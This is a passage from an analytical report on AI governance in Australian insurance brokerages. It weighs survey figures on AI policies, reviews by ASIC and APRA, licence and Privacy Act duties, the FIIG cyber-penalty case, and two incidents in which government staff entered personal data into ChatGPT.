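Connective reported that 3% of brokers had a formal policy, 11% had draft documents and over 40% had no governance at all. That leaves about 46% unaccounted for. Some of them may have informal rules, follow a policy from the larger group they work under, or not have known the answer. At least 51% had no finished policy of their own, because they had either a draft or nothing. The 97% figure is correct only if nobody in the unaccounted-for group had one either.

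This is quite likely if the survey offered everyone "formal policy" as an option, since a broker who had one would have chosen it. It would then be fair to say that 97% did not report a formal AI policy, but wrong to infer that 97% work without any rules. The 3% represents only about nine people.

Franklin later stretches the figure further to cover compliance instructions installed in the AI tool itself. He recommends these so that they apply to every request, and writes that Connective found 97% of brokers lack them. Connective's published results cover policies and governance but contain no figure on such instructions. Franklin trains brokers to use AI, and his article advertises a course that supplies such a setup.

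A missing policy can also matter less for a mortgage broker than for an insurance brokerage with staff. Connective notes that most of the businesses are led by their owner or a sole operator. Someone who works alone has nobody else to instruct, although they could still benefit from writing down which client data may go into which tool.

### Which findings hold up

In both US surveys and in Connective's, most respondents had no finished policy, however the unclear answers are counted. In the Big "I" council's survey, counting every draft and every unexplained answer as a policy brings the total to only 44% of agencies. The result also holds among AI users, the group in San Jose's headline about NIBA. At least 63% of US agencies used AI in some form. If all the agencies with a formal policy were among them, 50 of every 63 users, or 79%, would still lack one.

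The claim that most AI-using agencies have nothing in writing is less certain. If every agency that has a policy in development or gave an unexplained answer also uses AI, the share of AI-using agencies with no policy could be as low as 30%. Some firms counted in a headline as lacking a policy may be only weeks from finishing one.

Liberty Mutual's survey provides good evidence that individuals are ahead of their firms in using AI, and the interviews are consistent with this. More respondents said their agency had a well-defined AI policy (18%) than said it had implemented an AI tool (14%). Policies therefore lag behind what employees are already doing, perhaps with tools the agency never chose, rather than behind what agencies have adopted as firms. A principal who waits to buy an AI system before writing a policy may leave employees' current use of AI without rules.

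Liberty Mutual's figures also offer some support for Klipin's claim about speed, at least in the US. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, personal use rose by 28 points, while the share reporting a well-defined policy rose by six, from 12% to 18%, so the gap grew from 25 to 47 points. No comparable figures exist for Australian insurance brokerages.

The sponsors' interests are a reason for caution, but they don't all favour the same result. A software supplier can use low adoption to tell brokers that they are falling behind, or high adoption to tell them that everyone else has started. A finding that policies are missing is useful to anyone who sells compliance help, and Connective offers brokers a policy template alongside its AI platform. Liberty Mutual's 18% deserves somewhat more trust than Connective's 3%, because Liberty Mutual has less to gain from a particular policy figure and its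 sample was larger.

The surveys counted different things at different times, so NIBA's 91%, the US figures of 46% and 63%, and the UK's 20% cannot be used to rank the countries. The results also do not apply to finance as a whole, since 70% of the financial firms in the Business Wire survey had a policy on employees' use of AI. A multinational broker such as Marsh may have more in common with those firms than with most of NIBA's members.

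## What regulators found when they looked inside financial firms

Surveys such as NIBA's depend on what people say about their own firms. A regulator can also ask for a firm's policies, risk records and internal reports, and compare them with how the firm uses AI. ASIC and APRA have each done this with groups of financial firms, and both found written rules that had little effect on daily work.

### How a review differs from a survey

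ASIC's *Beware the gap* (Report 798, 2024) describes a firm that required staff to enter every model in a central register. The firm could truthfully have said in a survey that it had a register, but when ASIC asked for a list of its AI uses, it discovered that some models were missing and that staff had not always followed its system for managing models.

For that report, ASIC sent notices to 23 licensees, read their answers and supporting documents, and met 12 of them in June 2024. It did not test how individual models had affected consumers, so it could have missed problems that did not appear in the documents.

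ASIC also chose the firms it thought most likely to be using AI and warned that they did not represent their industries. Its percentages for these 23 firms therefore can't be used as estimates for all licensees.

In its letter on a later review, APRA (2026) did not disclose how many firms it had examined, so "few" could mean two out of ten or six out of thirty. ASIC had some reason to emphasise gaps, because in 2024 it supported mandatory rules for high-risk AI and used its findings in its contribution to the government's proposals. It still reported that most firms were using AI cautiously.

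### ASIC's report of October 2024

ASIC's figures date from December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The 23 licensees, from banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, reported 624 AI uses that affected consumers directly or indirectly, some still in development. Only 48 of these, or about 8%, involved generative AI. Most relied on older techniques, such as statistical models that predict whether a borrower will default. The report therefore contains little evidence about chatbots, the tools a small brokerage is most likely to use.

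Of the 23 licensees, 11 (48%) had no AI policy, guidance or checklist that mentioned fairness or bias. Thirteen (57%) had nothing in writing about telling consumers when AI was involved. No licensee appeared to have a specific process for consumers to challenge an AI outcome.

These figures do not show how many firms lacked any AI policy, because a firm with strict written rules on client data could still be among the 11 if those rules left out fairness. The closest match to NIBA's question is ASIC's finding that about half the licensees had updated their risk policies or procedures for AI, or written new ones. Most of the others relied on general documents such as codes of conduct and IT policies.

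Disclosure probably matters more than bias to a broker who uses AI to summarise files. One licensee used an outside supplier's AI to index documents from insurance claims, including sensitive personal information. It recognised that customers might be concerned but did not specifically tell them about the AI, relying instead on a general statement in its privacy policy about sharing data with third parties. A broker who uploads a client's claims history to a chatbot faces a similar choice between telling the client about the AI and relying on a general privacy statement.

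ASIC also compared how much AI each licensee used with how well developed its governance was:

| AI use | Governance | Licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Weak | 2 |
| Significant | Mature | 8 |
| Low | Weak | 9 |
| Low | Mature | 4 |

Governance had clearly fallen behind AI use at only two of the 23 firms. ASIC was more concerned about future use. Fourteen licensees planned to use more AI within a year. Thirteen of them were also improving their governance or planning to, but only one licensee appeared to have improved it before expanding its AI use. When it released the report, ASIC (2024) said that firms need adequate governance before they deploy AI.

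In one of ASIC's case studies, a licensee with ten AI uses had no AI policy and had not rated the risk of any of them. One of its models scored how likely consumers were to default, and a poor score could contribute to a refusal of credit. About ten months after the model went live, an internal report described it as a "black box" whose scores nobody could explain. The licensee kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model, and it still planned to expand its use of AI because it feared falling behind competitors.

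### APRA's review of large institutions

APRA examined selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. It published the results on 30 April 2026 and called for a "step-change" in how the firms it supervises manage AI risks (APRA, 2026).

All the firms were actively adopting AI, and most accepted that APRA's existing standards applied to it. But APRA found that few had "operationalised governance in practice", or turned their principles into routine work. The gaps included weak checks on models after launch and weak controls over changing or retiring them. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to question management properly, and APRA saw too much reliance on suppliers' presentations.

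APRA also found staff using AI tools outside the approved controls, even at some of Australia's largest financial institutions. In many cases, firms relied on telling staff the rules or detecting breaches afterwards, without technical restrictions to prevent them. For example, a firm might forbid staff to put client data into a personal chatbot account but not block the site on work computers.

At a minimum, APRA expects firms to have:

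- a framework of policies, standards or guidance, with reporting lines
- people accountable for each AI system from design to retirement
- an inventory of AI tools and uses
- human involvement in high-risk decisions
- staff training on the use, misuse and limits of AI

A brokerage that wrote a policy and did nothing else would meet only part of the first item. APRA scales its expectations to a firm's size and complexity, but it threatened stronger supervision or enforcement against firms that fail to manage their AI risks.

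ASIC had already observed a gap at two firms in 2024, although Libatique treats the two reviews as a progression from a potential gap that year to an observed one in 2026. APRA's 2026 review examined different institutions against its own standards. Both reviews found gaps in governance, but they did not measure whether governance got worse.

### The joint paper of August 2026

For the third exercise, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables in June and July 2026 with more than 600 people from over 380 entities. The exercise did not include inspections of firms. Their *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published on 27 August, summarises what participants told them. It does not include a count of firms with an AI policy, and participants had little reason to volunteer their own failures in front of regulators and competitors.

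The main subject was cyber security. The most capable AI models, called frontier AI, can help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses faster, so firms have less time to fix them or respond to an attack. Participants wanted boards to make the main decisions before an incident and to know which suppliers their firms depend on.

The paper includes example questions for boards, covering four areas. The last column of this table suggests what the questions could mean for a five-person brokerage.

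| Area | Questions for boards | Possible test in a small brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in an incident | Have we already decided when to escalate, what to shut down, how to recover and what to tell people? Have we tested those decisions under pressure? | Who can take the client database offline if the principal is on leave? |
| Basic cyber security | Can we find and fix critical weaknesses quickly enough? Have we tested recovery against faster attacks? Does a person oversee any AI security tools, and are they reliable? | Can staff restore client files from a backup that an attacker can't reach? |
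| Shared suppliers | Which providers support our critical operations? What happens if a common provider fails? | Can staff finish the 30 June renewals if the main software stops working on 28 June? |
| Cooperation | Do we work with the industry on shared risks? Are we handling legal, commercial and competition issues so that this is possible? | Would the brokerage warn its network about a fake invoice sent to a client? |

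ASIC's 2024 report has a separate list of questions that is much closer to a brokerage's ordinary use of AI than the questions above, which don't cover whether staff may upload a client's file to a chatbot or who must check an AI-made comparison. ASIC asks licensees to consider where they use AI, who is accountable for it, whether their policies give staff clear expectations, how they make sure staff comply, and how they check models from outside suppliers.

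Some of the coverage makes the August paper sound more like an inspection of AI governance than it was. Libatique says the paper's headline finding was that boards are making critical decisions for the first time during live incidents. But APRA and ASIC only warned that if a board would be debating those decisions for the first time during an incident, it should treat this as a priority gap. Libatique also derives a question about AI policies and risk registers from the paper's appendix, but the appendix has no such question. It may still be a sensible one for a broker to ask a client.

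### What ASIC plans for brokerages

ASIC's latest statements relevant to insurance brokerages are mainly about cyber security. Sellers reports in *ASIC's urgent letter puts insurers and brokers on notice* that ASIC sent every AFS licensee an open letter about AI-driven cyber threats in May 2026. The letter therefore applied directly to the 78% of brokerages that hold their own licence. In August, ASIC (2026) linked the joint paper to the letter's call for stronger defences.

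APRA and ASIC list mortgage brokers and financial advisers among the roundtable participants but do not mention insurance brokers by name. NIBA's *Regulators to Industry* nevertheless presents the joint paper as a message to insurance brokers too, and advises them to map their critical suppliers, test their response plans and make the hard decisions in advance. This is good advice for any brokerage, but following it would not produce an AI policy.

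The day before the joint paper came out, ASIC published a corporate plan setting out its priorities for 2026–27 and beyond. The plan's specific commitment on AI and consumers is to monitor banks' increasing use of AI (ASIC, 2026). Other work on AI concerns market manipulation, deepfakes and misinformation. The strategic priorities do not include a review of AI in insurance brokerages.

ASIC also plans to review businesses that help consumers with home insurance claims, particularly after disasters. These could include some brokers, although the plan's heading, "Disaster chasers", suggests a different kind of business. The review concerns their general practices, not their use of AI.

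Being left out of the plan doesn't exempt a brokerage from scrutiny. ASIC monitors whether licensees meet their obligations, and it can gather information from selected firms in any sector it regulates. In a release about the plan, ASIC (2026) also promised to examine how AI affects consumers generally, which is broad enough to include a broker's clients. But its resources are limited, so it concentrates on the most serious harms. A small brokerage is probably more likely to attract its attention through a complaint or a data breach than through a planned review of AI policies.

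It is therefore unclear what San Jose meant by regulators who "prepare to look more closely" at the industry's management of AI. The article's summary names neither a regulator nor a plan. A week earlier, Wood had written in the same publication that a Privacy Act change in December might force principals to act. If San Jose meant this change, the regulator would be the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which handles privacy, but a new legal duty can take effect without any inspections.

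The phrase could also refer to the general mood among regulators. In July, the law firm Clyde & Co warned in its bulletin *Australian insurance industry regulators signal that AI, cyber resilience and privacy* (2026) that APRA, ASIC and the OAIC would not wait for governance to catch up with AI use. In April, APRA was finalising its plan for supervising AI, but that plan covers insurers, not brokerages. The general mood seems the most likely explanation, since ASIC's August priorities contain nothing more specific to brokers, though ASIC could have added a review later.

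### From large institutions to a small brokerage

The firms in APRA's review have little in common with most brokerages. Insurance Australia Group (IAG), one of the country's largest insurers, plans to invest about A$400 million in AI and technology modernisation in the 2027 financial year, according to S&P Global's *Australia's general insurers scale up AI as regulators urge risk management* (2026). More than 60% of its workforce regularly uses AI, and its staff have published over 90 AI agents, which are programs that can carry out multi-step tasks. A brokerage with twelve people has nothing on that scale to govern and probably has no internal audit team to train.

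Both licensees in ASIC's sample whose governance lagged were relatively small, but two cases can't establish that small firms are worse at governing AI. If about half of the 23 licensees were small, two picked at random would both be small roughly a quarter of the time. Neither of the lagging licensees used generative AI, so their problems were not with chatbots.

In the 2024 review, outside suppliers had developed the models in 30% of AI uses, and four licensees depended on them for every model. Most small brokerages are probably in the same position, because they can't afford to build their own tools. One licensee told ASIC that suppliers were reluctant to share much beyond marketing literature, and a brokerage with five staff is unlikely to get more information than that.

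When many firms use one tool, such as COVA, its mistakes can affect all of them. If an update caused the tool to misread a flood exclusion, the same error could enter hundreds of policy comparisons before anyone noticed, whereas a broker who misreads a policy affects only their own clients. Buying a second product may not help if both run on the same model. APRA found that even large institutions had trouble seeing what the AI in their software was built on, and that few had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier.

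A small brokerage has less bargaining power than a bank, but it may find it easier to manage without an AI tool. If the supplier fails, staff can go back to reading policies themselves, provided they have the time and still know how. A network or licence holder can ask the supplier for things that a single office can't, such as notice of model changes or data breaches.

Brokerages could easily share the other problem, which is policies that exist only on paper. A principal could download and sign a template in an afternoon, and the brokerage would then count as having a policy in NIBA's figures, even if staff kept using AI as before. The regulators' findings suggest that the share of brokerages with a formal policy will overstate how many have their AI use under control.

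A policy can also fail to cover tools that the firm already has. One licensee had introduced a requirement to consider telling consumers about AI, but did not apply it to a model that had affected insurance claimants for years. "It wasn't in our process then; it is now," the licensee told ASIC. A brokerage could make the same mistake by applying a new policy only to tools it buys afterwards.

Firms can also promise human review without saying what it involves. Most licensees told ASIC that a person was involved in most of their models, but for some this meant using the output to inform a human decision, and for others only testing the model from time to time. If a brokerage's AI policy requires "human review" without defining it, one broker may check every line of a comparison against the policy wordings while another only skims it for spelling mistakes. The principal of a small office may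 notice the difference, but if the principal is the one skimming, probably nobody will.

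## What the law and the courts require of a brokerage that uses AI

Neither the law on financial services licences nor the Privacy Act requires an insurance brokerage to have an AI policy. But both impose duties that a brokerage will struggle to meet, or to prove it has met, if its staff use AI without written rules.

### What a brokerage has to write down

A standard condition of an AFS licence requires the firm to have measures that ensure it meets its obligations. *AFS licensing* (2022, updated March 2026), a guide from the regulator ASIC, explains that these can be processes, procedures or other arrangements. ASIC expects firms to document these measures "in some form", including who is responsible and what records the firm keeps.

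ASIC uses "expects", which is weaker than "requires", for what it looks for when it assesses a firm. Firms are free to comply in other ways, but ASIC warns that a firm without such documents will find it harder to comply and to show that it does.

A brokerage could add its AI rules to its compliance manual or privacy procedures, and doesn't need a separate document for them. ASIC accepts that a very small business might need only a checklist of its main compliance risks. For a five-person brokerage, that could be a page naming the approved AI tools and the person who checks AI-generated comparisons.

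ASIC expects a brokerage's compliance measures to cover the specific risks of its business and to tell staff what they need to do. Firms also need to review these measures when the business changes. Using a chatbot for renewals is surely such a change, so a brokerage would have trouble defending a 2019 manual that never mentions AI.

### Two mistakes under the licence duties

Section 912A of the Corporations Act sets out the general duties of licence holders. APRA-regulated firms are exempt from the two duties on resources and risk management, but brokerages are not.

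Suppose the cabinet maker's broker makes two mistakes during the renewal. The table shows how each could indicate a breach of the brokerage's duties.

| Duty of the licence holder | The broker pastes the client's file into a personal chatbot account | The broker sends an unchecked AI summary that omits a flood exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Provide services efficiently, honestly and fairly | The firm may have broken a promise of confidentiality | The advice may fall below a competent standard |
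| Have adequate people, technology and money | The firm may have given staff no suitable tool | Nobody may have had time to read the policy wording |
| Have adequate risk management systems | The firm may never have considered the risk | The firm may have no control for AI errors, or one that nobody follows |
| Train representatives and take reasonable steps to ensure they comply | The broker may not know how a personal account differs from a business one | The broker may not know that a fluent summary can be incomplete |

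In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, a case about a bond dealer, Justice Derrington (2026) restated the tests for whether a firm has met its duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. Courts consider the steps the firm takes to comply and whether its performance meets the reasonable standard that the public is entitled to expect. A single mistake doesn't prove a breach, because the duty doesn't require perfection.

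A brokerage would therefore be in a fairly good position if its second reader had overlooked the flood exclusion once, but not if it had let brokers send unchecked summaries for a year, even if only one client had complained.

Pasting a client file into an AI tool could breach a confidentiality clause in the brokerage's terms of engagement, and the broker may never have read that clause. According to ASIC, a firm that breaches a contract with its clients may fail to act efficiently, honestly and fairly even if it has met its other general duties.

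Licence holders can outsource work such as product research or storing client records, including to the supplier of a specialist tool, but they remain responsible for meeting their duties. ASIC expects them to choose providers carefully and monitor their performance. A brokerage can do this, at least roughly, with a tool it has bought, but not with a personal chatbot account it doesn't know about.

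The maximum penalty for a company is the greatest of 50,000 penalty units, three times the benefit from the breach, or 10% of annual turnover up to a cap. In early 2023 a unit was worth A$275, so 50,000 units came to A$13.75 million. The same maximum applied to a five-person company as to a multinational, though courts set penalties far below it for most firms. ASIC can also add conditions to a licence, suspend it or cancel it.

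### When an authorised representative makes the mistake

If the brokerage works under another firm's licence, ASIC would pursue the licence holder first. The licence holder must take reasonable steps to ensure that its representatives comply with financial services law, and ASIC counts authorised representatives, employees and directors as representatives. Under the Corporations Act, the licence holder is also generally responsible to the client for what the representative does.

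If a licence holder has 190 authorised representatives and few of them visit its intranet, posting an AI policy there would be poor evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. ASIC expects licence holders to monitor their representatives enough to determine whether they are complying. The licence holder could ask each business which AI tools it uses and check a sample of its client letters.

The authorised representative still bears some responsibility. It may have broken its agreement with the licence holder, and it may have privacy obligations of its own.

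### Giving client information to an AI supplier

The Privacy Act contains the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which limit how businesses handle information about individuals. The home address of the cabinet-making company's owner and a worker's back injury are both personal information, but the company's turnover is not. The injury gets extra protection because it is health information.

A business that collects personal information for one purpose can generally disclose it for another only if the person consents or would reasonably expect a related use. A client who hands over a claims history to get insurance expects the broker to send it to insurers. It is much less certain that the client expects a chatbot company to receive it, particularly if the company may use it to train later models.

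If an overseas supplier receives the information, the business must generally also take reasonable steps to ensure that the supplier handles it properly. Its privacy policy must state whether the business is likely to disclose information overseas and, where practicable, to which countries. According to OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, routing data through a foreign server is usually a "use" and not a disclosure. That exception is harder to apply to a supplier that stores prompts and can read them.

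The first privacy principle comes closer than anything else in the Privacy Act to requiring AI rules. It requires a business to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance. The OAIC's examples include staff training, supervision, and an assessment of privacy risks before a new project. What is reasonable depends on the size of the business and the sensitivity of the information, but inconvenience alone does not excuse a business from taking a step.

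The law also makes these procedures compulsory, but the OAIC only suggests that firms consider recording them in writing. The law does require a privacy policy, which describes for the public how the business handles personal information but doesn't cover which chatbot a broker should use.

### The change of 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, a business covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. The new duty applies when three conditions are met:

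- the business has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that individual

The policy must then describe the kinds of personal information involved, the kinds of decisions the program makes alone, and the kinds it helps a person make. The OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) came out on 30 September, ten weeks before the deadline.

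The rule can still cover a decision that a person approves at the end. According to *Automated decision making*, a guide by the law firm Corrs, it covers a program even if the program only recommends or guides, as long as its output is a key factor in the person's decision. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* adds that it matters how heavily the person relies on the program and whether they can override it.

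Ordinary office software mostly falls outside the rule. The lawyers Clarke, Dawson and colleagues (2026) note that the official explanation of the law generally excludes word processing and basic calculation. OAIC's consultation document, the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), gives two spreadsheets as examples. The rule covers one that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline to help staff decide whom to attend to first, but not one that works out a person's age from their date of birth, because that calculation is too minor.

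The same paper describes a fictional agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applicants for aged care and recommend who is eligible, though a person always makes the final decision. The OAIC asked for opinions on whether this would be covered, which suggests that even the regulator did not find AI-assisted work an easy case.

For a broker arranging home insurance for an individual, the rule would probably apply as follows.

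| Use of AI | Does the privacy policy need to disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Drafting a letter after the broker has chosen a policy | No, since the AI plays no part in the choice |
| Summarising last year's file as background | Generally no, unless the broker relies on the summary to decide something important |
| Comparing policies and recommending one, which the broker nearly always accepts | Probably yes, since the recommendation is a key factor |
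| Automatically declining to help clients with several past claims | Very likely yes, since it could limit their access to insurance |

The third row is debatable, because the client chooses the policy and the insurer decides whether to offer it. But a broker who presents only one option has made a decision that affects the client's cover. HopgoodGanim Lawyers give software that assesses insurance applications as an example, and the OAIC's paper mentions a life insurance contract. Both examples fit an insurer's systems better than a broker's comparison table.

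Much of a commercial broker's work may fall outside the rule because the rule protects individuals, and a decision about a company's workshop cover mainly affects the company. If the cabinet maker were a sole trader, the policy would belong to an individual, and the broker would find it harder to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

It is also unclear whether a brokerage has "arranged for" a program that an employee uses on a personal account without telling anyone. A principal who wants an accurate privacy policy will have to ask staff what they use, which may be the most useful effect of the change. But a brokerage could meet the direct obligation by adding a paragraph to its website and still have no rules for its staff.

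The change also does not ban any use of AI or give clients a right to challenge a decision. Western Australia went further in July 2026 by requiring organisations under its state privacy law to notify people about significant automated decisions and let them ask for a person to intervene.

The OAIC has begun enforcing privacy law more actively. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* describes a 2026 review of privacy policies, with penalties of up to A$66,000 for transparency failures. The review targeted businesses that collect information in person, such as property, health and car businesses, so brokers were not its main subject. On 3 December, a week before the new rule's start date, OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers.

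### Does the small-business exemption help?

Many small brokerages may not have to follow the Privacy Act. According to *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026), a guide by the software supplier leymish/labs, businesses with annual turnover of A$3 million or less are generally exempt. The exceptions include health services that hold health information, businesses that trade in personal information, and Commonwealth contractors.

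Turnover here means income from all sources. The premiums that a broker collects and passes on to insurers are presumably not income, but commissions and fees are. A brokerage that earns 20% of the premiums it handles would need to handle A$15 million in premiums to reach A$3 million in turnover, so a five-person office could easily be below that threshold. Holding the injured worker's details wouldn't by itself remove the exemption, because a brokerage doesn't provide a health service.

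A brokerage exempt from the Privacy Act still has to meet its licence duties, and ASIC could treat careless handling of client files as a failure of risk management. A licence holder, network or insurer may also require privacy standards by contract. The exemption therefore probably means a small brokerage doesn't need the new paragraph in its privacy policy, but pasting client files into a chatbot could still breach its licence duties or a contract.

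### The three court cases

ASIC has taken three licence holders to court over cyber security. None of them is an insurance brokerage, and the cases are not about AI.

The first was RI Advice, a financial advice licensee. ASIC began the case in August 2020, according to Allens' *Lessons learned from ASIC's enforcement action against FIIG* (2026). In 2022 the Federal Court found that RI Advice had breached its duties by failing to manage cyber risk adequately. The incidents behind the case occurred at its authorised representatives' practices, so the ruling is a useful precedent for any brokerage that licenses others.

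FIIG Securities, the bond dealer, was the second. In May 2023 attackers began downloading about 385 gigabytes of data from the firm, including clients' personal information. FIIG held passport and bank account details and tax file numbers, and it notified about 18,000 clients that their information might have been exposed, according to ASIC (2026). In February 2026 the court ordered FIIG to pay a A$2.5 million penalty and A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs, and to hire an independent expert to review its security.

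FIIG's penalty was the first civil penalty for cyber failures under the general licence duties, as Libatique noted. It was about 6% of the theoretical maximum of A$41.25 million. FIIG had cooperated, its failures were not deliberate, and it bore most of the known financial losses itself.

Derrington stressed that a successful attack doesn't by itself show that a firm broke the law, since no firm can prevent every attack. FIIG was at fault for its poor defences over more than four years. It had kept passwords in files on its network, left known weaknesses unfixed and failed to check security alerts daily. Its training consisted of telling new staff that the policies existed and, in 2022, sending two emails about phishing.

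FIIG had written information security policies but admitted that it had not fully carried out some of the procedures in them. That admission was the basis for the finding that its risk management was inadequate. ASIC reported that FIIG also admitted that following its policies could have helped it detect the attack earlier and prevent some or all of the downloads.

A brokerage that signs a template AI policy and ignores it could be in a similar position, because it would have a written list of controls it hadn't applied. Having no policy is not much safer, since adequate risk management also includes identifying risks and choosing controls.

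The third case is against Fortnum Private Wealth, another financial advice licensee. ASIC filed it in 2025, and it was still before the courts when Libatique reported on it in September 2026.

### Would the same reasoning apply to AI?

Libatique argues that the duties in the FIIG case apply equally to brokers who use AI for client communication or drafting. This is correct about the duties, since section 912A covers risk management in general and doesn't single out any technology. ASIC also takes a broad view of the duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. Mallesons' *How the general efficiently, honestly and fairly obligation has adapted* observes that ASIC has applied the duty even where there was no direct link to a financial service.

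It is less clear what a court would require a brokerage to do about AI. In FIIG's case, the parties could list specific measures, such as installing critical security updates within 30 days. No comparable list exists for checking an AI summary. One expert might want a broker to read the whole policy wording, while another might accept a check of the exclusions and sums insured.

The FIIG judgment is also a weaker precedent than its penalty suggests. The firm admitted the breaches, and the court accepted facts and a penalty that the two sides had agreed, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute over how much security the law required. A brokerage that contested a case about AI could dispute every step of it.

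The standard expected of a brokerage would also depend on its size. The agreed standard for FIIG took account of its business and resources, the information it held and the roughly A$3 billion or more in client assets it controlled. FIIG employed between 9 and 14 IT staff. A brokerage with five people in total could reasonably argue that it needed much simpler controls, though it would still need some.

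The two mistakes in the cabinet maker's renewal differ in how closely they resemble the FIIG case. Pasting the file into a chatbot is fairly similar, because the firm has lost control of confidential information. But a supplier storing a file under its terms of service is very different from a criminal publishing documents on the dark web. ASIC would probably struggle to show a failure on FIIG's scale if it brought a case about one pasted file that nobody else had seen.

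Courts already expect licence holders to be competent when they give advice, so ASIC wouldn't need the FIIG precedent to act on the missing flood exclusion, which has little to do with cyber security. A broker who gives a client wrong advice can do little to excuse it by saying that AI wrote the first draft.

### The Code of Practice

Brokers who subscribe to the Insurance Brokers Code of Practice accept further commitments, and a compliance committee monitors whether they keep them. The rules most relevant to AI are general ones, such as the draft Code's requirement for accurate records.

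NIBA revised the Code after an independent review in 2025 that made 14 recommendations. In April 2026 the Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman (ASBFEO) urged NIBA to adopt them all. In *Insurance Brokers Code of Practice revision* (2026), ASBFEO supports a recommendation to require brokers to give competent advice based on information that is neither misleading nor deceptive. An AI summary that omitted a policy's flood exclusion would fail that test even if the broker had acted in good faith. However, the new Code may not include this wording.

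The ombudsman also wanted the Code's promises to be contractually enforceable, so that clients could go to court over them. This would matter to small firms like the cabinet maker's, which often count as wholesale clients because much business insurance falls outside the legal definition of a retail product. The law treats wholesale clients as about as capable as large companies. The general licence duties still apply to services for them, but some of the protections for retail clients do not.

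### Professional indemnity insurance

Brokerages buy professional indemnity insurance to cover claims that their advice caused a loss. There is little public information on whether Australian insurers ask brokerages about AI when selling this cover, or exclude losses that AI causes, so a brokerage would need to check its own policy and application form.

If the policy has no specific exclusion, an insurer might well treat the flood mistake as ordinary negligent advice, because the broker sent the summary. Cover for the pasted file is less clear, because some of the costs, such as notifying clients, may belong under a cyber policy, and either policy could exclude fines.

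A brokerage can make the same mistake on its own insurance application that brokers warn clients about at every renewal. Suppose the form asks whether the brokerage uses generative AI, and the principal answers no because the firm has never bought a tool. If two brokers use personal AI accounts every day, that answer is wrong, and the insurer may be able to reduce what it pays on a later claim if the principal should have known.

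## What goes wrong without rules, and what a written policy can change

No AI incident at an insurance brokerage appears to be public. In *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* (Hughes, 2026), Dru Corfield, an associate at SDV Fenchurch, a law firm that handles insurance coverage disputes, said the firm had not yet seen an incident in broking where an AI agent exceeded its instructions. Corfield was referring only to AI agents, not to more ordinary errors such as a chatbot summary that omits an exclusion.

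AI mistakes at brokerages may be fairly common even if few become public, because most would come to light as a client's complaint or a professional indemnity claim, and firms usually settle those in private. Brokers reported 5,417 breaches of their Code for 2025, affecting 14,842 clients, according to the Insurance Brokers Code Compliance Committee's *Brokers urged to strengthen renewal processes* (2026). Common root causes included failing to follow procedure, manual error and system failure, as Insurance News' *Missed renewal reminders the top cause of broker breaches* reports. A broker who sent an unchecked AI summary could record the error under any of these causes. Another 140 brokers reported no breaches, but the committee does not accept this as proof of perfect compliance.

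Insurers of US lawyers are already seeing claims over AI, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026). Lawyers' mistakes probably come to light sooner than brokers' because judges and opponents read what lawyers file. If a broker misses a flood exclusion, the mistake may go unnoticed until the client's workshop floods.

The fullest official accounts of AI misuse by Australian staff come from two state government agencies. Both held the kind of personal information that brokers keep, though neither sells insurance.

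### A court report drafted with ChatGPT

In 2023 a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) concluded that the worker had entered names and other personal information, which disclosed it to OpenAI, the overseas company that runs ChatGPT. The worker admitted using the tool to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering anything that identified the family.

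The report also wrongly counted a doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' good care, when the child's father had used that doll for sexual purposes. The worker did not correct this before the report went to court. A legal officer noticed the problems about a week later, when reviewing the report for another hearing. The errors did not change the court's decision.

The worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, had a policy on acceptable use of technology, a code of conduct and online courses on privacy and security. It argued that the worker had broken several parts of the technology policy. In May 2023 it had also held three sessions for managers on the risks of generative AI, expecting them to brief their teams.

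But the department had no rules on AI tools, no AI training for ordinary staff and no block on ChatGPT. The regulator decided that staff could not be expected to work out from general documents whether they could use such a tool. It found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure.

A rule against entering client information into ChatGPT might well have prevented this. Colleagues had known for three or four months that the worker used ChatGPT, and some had watched a demonstration that used clients' names. If the department had told everyone about such a rule, at least one of them might have objected or told a manager.

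After the incident, the department issued guidance on generative AI. The regulator considered the guidance broadly fit for purpose, but still judged the risks in child protection "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". It ordered the department to ban generative AI tools for child protection staff and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, until November 2026.

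Most brokers' files are less sensitive than that, so a brokerage could reasonably rely more on a written rule, though this is harder to justify for an injured worker's medical history.

### A spreadsheet of flood-recovery applicants

In March 2025 a temporary staff member at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet contained information about 2,031 people in a program for owners of flood-prone homes. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* lists names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information among the contents. A client list that a broker exports to Excel could contain similar information.

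The authority told the public about the breach more than six months later, when it believed up to 3,000 people could be affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. Its investigators have found no evidence that anyone else obtained the data.

The rules that applied at the time are less clear. The authority had not authorised the tool, but its account does not mention an AI policy in force in March 2025. An independent review later called for "stronger action-oriented policies", clearer decision-making and more regular reviews of data security. Staff may therefore have had rules that set out principles but did not explain how to handle a spreadsheet.

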